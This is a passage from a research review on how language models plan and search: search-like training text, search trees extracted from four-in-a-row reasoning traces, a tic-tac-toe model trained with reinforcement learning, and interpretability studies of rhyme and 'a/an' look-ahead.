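where *L* is the length of the chains and *q* is the share of facts missing from them. With two-step chains and half the facts missing, *z* is 1 and *β* is 0.5. With four-step chains, *β* rises to about 0.58. It always stays between one third and two thirds, so in this model both kinds of training matter. On the web, text that shows the process is probably much rarer than that. The formula is also about using familiar facts in new places, which is easier than choosing among branches.

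Search traces and search-like web text differ most in how well a model can predict the next line from the earlier ones. In an A\* trace with fixed tie-breaking, the earlier lines determine the next one, whereas "that didn't work either" in a debugging thread depends on a computer the model has no access to. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left the evaluation of positions out of Stream of Search because they thought models were more likely to develop their own representations of steps that stay implicit. That can only work if the text contains enough information to compute the missing step. Where it doesn't, the model can learn how people write after a failure but not how to recognize one. This would help explain why models often recover after someone adds "Wait" but seldom write it themselves.

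### From written search to internal planning

None of this is a reason to expect internal planning. The best argument that it could develop is that the web often presents the same kind of problem both with and without the steps of its solution. For example, a textbook shows how to work out an integral, while an answer key gives only the result. Dualformer was deliberately trained on such a mixture and became much better at answering without writing out a search trace.

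Text that leaves out the search may be more useful for learning to plan internally than text that includes it. The writer of a proof often chooses the first line because of how the proof will end. A model that could work out the ending in its activations would predict that first line better, and it could begin learning to do so from the many easy problems on the web. If this argument is right, training on the polished text that Gandhi and colleagues consider a weakness rewards look-ahead. But common kinds of proof also have standard openings, and a model can predict most first lines from those patterns without knowing the ending.

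In the Countdown experiments, Qwen stopped writing out some of its evaluation. Early in reinforcement learning, it wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. It must have compared each result with the target internally, but this is a single comparison, and it still wrote out the search.

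*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares fine-tuning on moves alone with fine-tuning on reasoning traces, using game puzzles and models with 20 to 680 million parameters. Training on moves alone gave better first attempts, but in the larger models, training on traces gave the best chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right. The traces seem to have widened the range of moves the models considered without improving their first choice. A mistake in the position encoding setup may have put the longer traces at a disadvantage.

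*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports a more striking failure on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about finding the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The researchers turned off a language model's written reasoning and fine-tuned it to give the finished grid directly, first on 37,201 examples and then on all the official puzzles with known answers. It solved none of nine input grids, even though they came from five puzzles in its own training data. With written reasoning, the original model solved 959 of 1,076 training grids. Nine grids is a small sample, and failure on familiar puzzles may mean that the fine-tuning itself was ineffective. Even so, the model's skill at written reasoning did not enable it to solve these grids without writing the reasoning out.

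The evidence therefore supports a fairly strong link between search-like text and written search, but only a weak one to internal planning. In laboratory experiments, models internalized written steps when researchers removed those steps in a controlled way. Steps are also missing from web text, but haphazardly, and often so is the information needed to reconstruct them.

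## How language models plan when tested

Some researchers have checked whether a trained language model's written reasoning contains a search and whether the model's choice depends on that search. Others have tested for internal planning by looking in the activations for words that the model has not yet written.

### Search trees in written reasoning

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably much rarer online than chess, so the models had less chance to learn good moves from game records. Commercial models such as GPT-5 return only summaries of their reasoning, so the researchers analysed the 14 models whose full reasoning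 they could read, including DeepSeek-R1. These models produced 9,696 reasoning traces.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. The moves a model considered for itself formed the first level, the replies it expected from the opponent formed the second, and so on. GPT-5 was instructed to include only moves named in the text. A person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand, and the two versions matched in depth for 98.6 percent of them and matched entirely for 75 percent. Most of the mismatches were small.

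The trees were shallow. A model's longest line averaged 1.78 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and individual models' averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in the same game. But that research inferred people's search from the moves they played, while the models' trees include only what the models wrote down.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, wrote larger trees and won more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, with the same weights. Win rate depended on how many first moves a model considered. Once the researchers accounted for that, tree depth did not predict the win rate.

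### Which part of the tree predicts the move

To find out whether the deeper parts of a tree affected the choice, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move from the tree. They scored boards with a formula *h* that counts features such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. They then gave each position *s* the value

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,V(s'),$$

where *s′* is the best continuation in the tree for whichever side is to move. At *γ* = 0, only the board right after the model's own move counts. At *γ* = 1, the value comes entirely from the ends of the lines, as in an ordinary search.

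In the two-move game from the start, suppose the board looks worth 3 right after A and 1 right after B. After the opponent's best reply, A is worth −4 and B is worth 1. A's value is 3 − 7*γ*, while B's is always 1, so a player switches from A to B once *γ* exceeds about 0.29.

The best-fitting *γ* was close to zero for every model. When the two versions predicted different moves, the one that ignores replies was right 1,236 times and the one that uses the whole tree was right 512 times. With a more general set of board features, *γ* was still zero for 10 of 13 models, and the highest value was 0.44.

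The whole-tree version may have been at a disadvantage. If a trace follows move A as far as the opponent's reply but only names move B, the formula compares a board with an extra opposing piece to one without it. That would make the moves a model examined most closely look worse. The researchers checked that their fitting method could tell the two rules apart in simulated data, but this doesn't rule out the problem.

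The researchers also deleted parts of three models' traces and had each model choose its move again from what was left. The table gives the share of moves that changed for each model.

| Part of the trace removed | Moves changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that name only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
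| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that name only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |
| Final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

Removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the model's choice, so the written reasoning clearly matters. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper analysis has almost no effect. This may be too strong, because a paragraph that names only the candidate move can still give the verdict of a longer analysis, such as "this wins by force". The model could then rely on that verdict even after the deeper lines were removed.

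The last row doesn't show whether the models compare their options, because removing the case for a rejected move should leave the chosen move ahead even if the model compared the two carefully. A better test would be to rewrite the discussion so that the rejected move appears to win.

Still, the models name several moves, and their choices are fairly predictable from a rule that scores each resulting board and favours the best. This is search in the sense used here, but mostly one move deep. The scoring formula can also detect an opponent's three in a row without playing out the winning reply. Models that gave more weight to such threats won more often, so much of their skill may come from amortized evaluation of the moves they write down.

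### Written plans in tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. They rewarded legal moves, the right format and correct answers. The best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose an optimal move in 8.0 percent of positions before training and 75.6 percent afterwards. Memorizing boards does not explain this improvement. When the researchers kept some boards out of training, along with all their rotations and reflections, accuracy was 71.9 percent on those boards and 72.9 percent on the training boards.

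The trained model sometimes wrote plans several moves long. In one example, it was playing O on this board:

| O | O | X |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | empty |
| empty | O | X |

The model, playing O, wrote that taking the empty square in the middle row would make X block in the centre, and that this would force a win. But X already has the centre, and O loses whichever move it makes, because X can complete a line on either empty square. Nagar and Tan count the chosen move as optimal, but either legal move would have counted, because both lose equally fast.

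To see what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1.00 before and after the model's training. A probe for the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a threat to block, scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after. Training therefore greatly improved the model's accuracy without measurably increasing the strategic information available at that point.

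However, the researchers did not probe the activations while the model was writing its plans, so they would have missed any threat the model worked out at that stage. Their results are good evidence that a written plan can be wrong about the board and still come with a move that counts as optimal, but they don't show that the model never looks ahead.

The researchers used activation patching to find where the move becomes fixed. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves, then copied the activation at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the first board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. By layer 25 the activation evidently contains the choice or something close to it, but the model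 could have reached it by looking ahead or by recognizing a pattern.

A reliable search would also choose matching moves on a board and its mirror image. When both boards had only one best move, the trained model's moves matched only about 60 percent of the time. A search that made frequent mistakes could score just as low, but this result and the unchanged probes together suggest that the model mostly learned which board features go with which moves.

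### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of internal planning in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of the line before choosing a rhyme, or chosen "rabbit" first.

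The researchers trained a second network to approximate part of the model's computation with 30 million features, many of which represent recognizable concepts. They then worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to find the features that contributed to it. Some important features were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

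Next, they changed these features in the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features had also helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

The researchers could also insert a word that the model had not been planning to use. After a first line about moonlight that ended in "light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word, either "green" or "rabbit", 70 percent of the time. The researchers tried inserting "green" at other positions in one poem, but only inserting it at the line break had any effect.

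The researchers replaced a future target, and the model wrote a different line to reach the new one, which is look-ahead by the definition used here. Nobody has yet run this kind of test on Leela's future moves. Look-ahead may not be the model's usual method, though, because the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes.

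"Rabbit" and "habit" are the closest these studies come to finding alternatives inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several possibilities in advance, but both words could become active just because they fit the rhyme, with "rabbit" more active because of the carrot. The experiment doesn't show the model working out a line for each word and comparing the results. Researchers could test for that comparison by making it hard to write a good line ending in "rabbit" while keeping the carrot and the rhyme. If the model were searching, its preference should shift to "habit" before it started the line.

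### Testing more models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme with "wing" into a rhyme with "light", they averaged a model's activations over many first lines with each ending and added the difference, slightly enlarged, at a single position:

$$s=1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}}-\bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}).$$

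With this change, Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above" with "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct rhyme.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. If the remaining words led up to "light", the model should choose a word ending in that sound more often than chance, even with no sign that the text came from a poem. All 23 models did so. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal and exists in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

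That conclusion depends partly on where they changed the activations. Changing them at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but the model reads the sound it has to match from that word, so this is a little like changing the word in the prompt. A model could look back at that word whenever it needed the rhyme, without having chosen an ending in advance. Changing the activations at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

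Ma and Rui found a similar difference using probes and patching in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activation at the line break, and compared them with probes on the first token of the new line. In Gemma 3, the line-break probes' advantage in accuracy grew steadily with model size, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest models showed a clear advantage.

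Probes could read the rhyme at the line break whether or not the model used it there. When Ma and Rui replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of its lines. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never switched, though both are larger, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The estimate for Gemma is rough because it comes from only five pairs of poems, with rates from 40 to 90 percent.

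As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text. When predicting words eight tokens ahead, about the distance from the line break to the rhyme, the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequency. Models don't seem to usually represent specific words that far in advance. A rhyme is unusual because the first line already narrows the choice.

### Planning only a word or two ahead

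Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning, in which a representation of a later word must both cause the model to write that word and shape the words that lead up to it. Their simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to use the word "accountant" before writing it.

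Of the Qwen3 models tested, the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. Suppressing features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely, but strengthening random features did not.

Small models also wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They could calculate the number correctly but did not use it one word earlier to choose the verb. Working out what comes next and preparing for it are therefore separate abilities, and preparing improved more slowly with model size.

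Couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme did not make that ending any more likely than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen traced the computation and found that the model usually wrote most of the second line before retrieving the rhyme sound from the first.

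This seems to conflict with Maar's result, but both could be true if models prepare for a rhyme mainly in the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found features for specific words that could produce short phrases such as "in the night", though only in a minority of couplets. Such a phrase could be enough to pass Maar's completion test without a plan for the whole line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads, which usually mattered most towards the end of the line.

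Another experiment by Hanna and Ameisen shows that a probe can suggest planning where there is little or none. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced an animal. For some models, probes could predict the animal fairly well from the end of the prompt. The researchers then replaced the activations at that position in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model wrote the other animal less than 10 percent of the time and usually kept the original. The probe had probably detected clues to the likely animal rather than a choice the model had already made.

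In all these language tests, the future target is a word, a sound or a number. None of the tests shows a model generating several continuations internally, evaluating where each leads and choosing the best. The star-graph tests don't show this either, because GPT-5.4 could have answered by tracing a single path back from the goal.

### What came from pretraining and what came later

Some of this planning can develop in pretraining alone. Hanna and Ameisen found that base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better at choosing "an" than the post-trained versions. Maar and colleagues also found that base models prepared for rhymes.

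Later training can strengthen these abilities. In Maar's tests, instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions and generally showed stronger signs of planning. On the sentences about dogs, the Qwen3 models with later training did much better than the base models, possibly because that training included a lot of mathematics. However, these comparisons group together all training after pretraining, so they can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of fine-tuning on written examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the four-in-a-row players had also finished all their training before they were tested.

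The tic-tac-toe study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing the same models before and after it. But those models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study cannot show what they had learned from pretraining alone. No published study appears to have run the same causal test of planning on one model after pretraining, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that reinforcement learning would encourage planning more than pretraining does. In pretraining, as in the star-graph experiments, a model is given the correct "an" even if it predicted "a", but when it learns from its own text, it has to continue from its mistake. The tic-tac-toe results don't show such an effect, but those models were small and were rewarded for one move at a time, so they never had to continue from a bad move.
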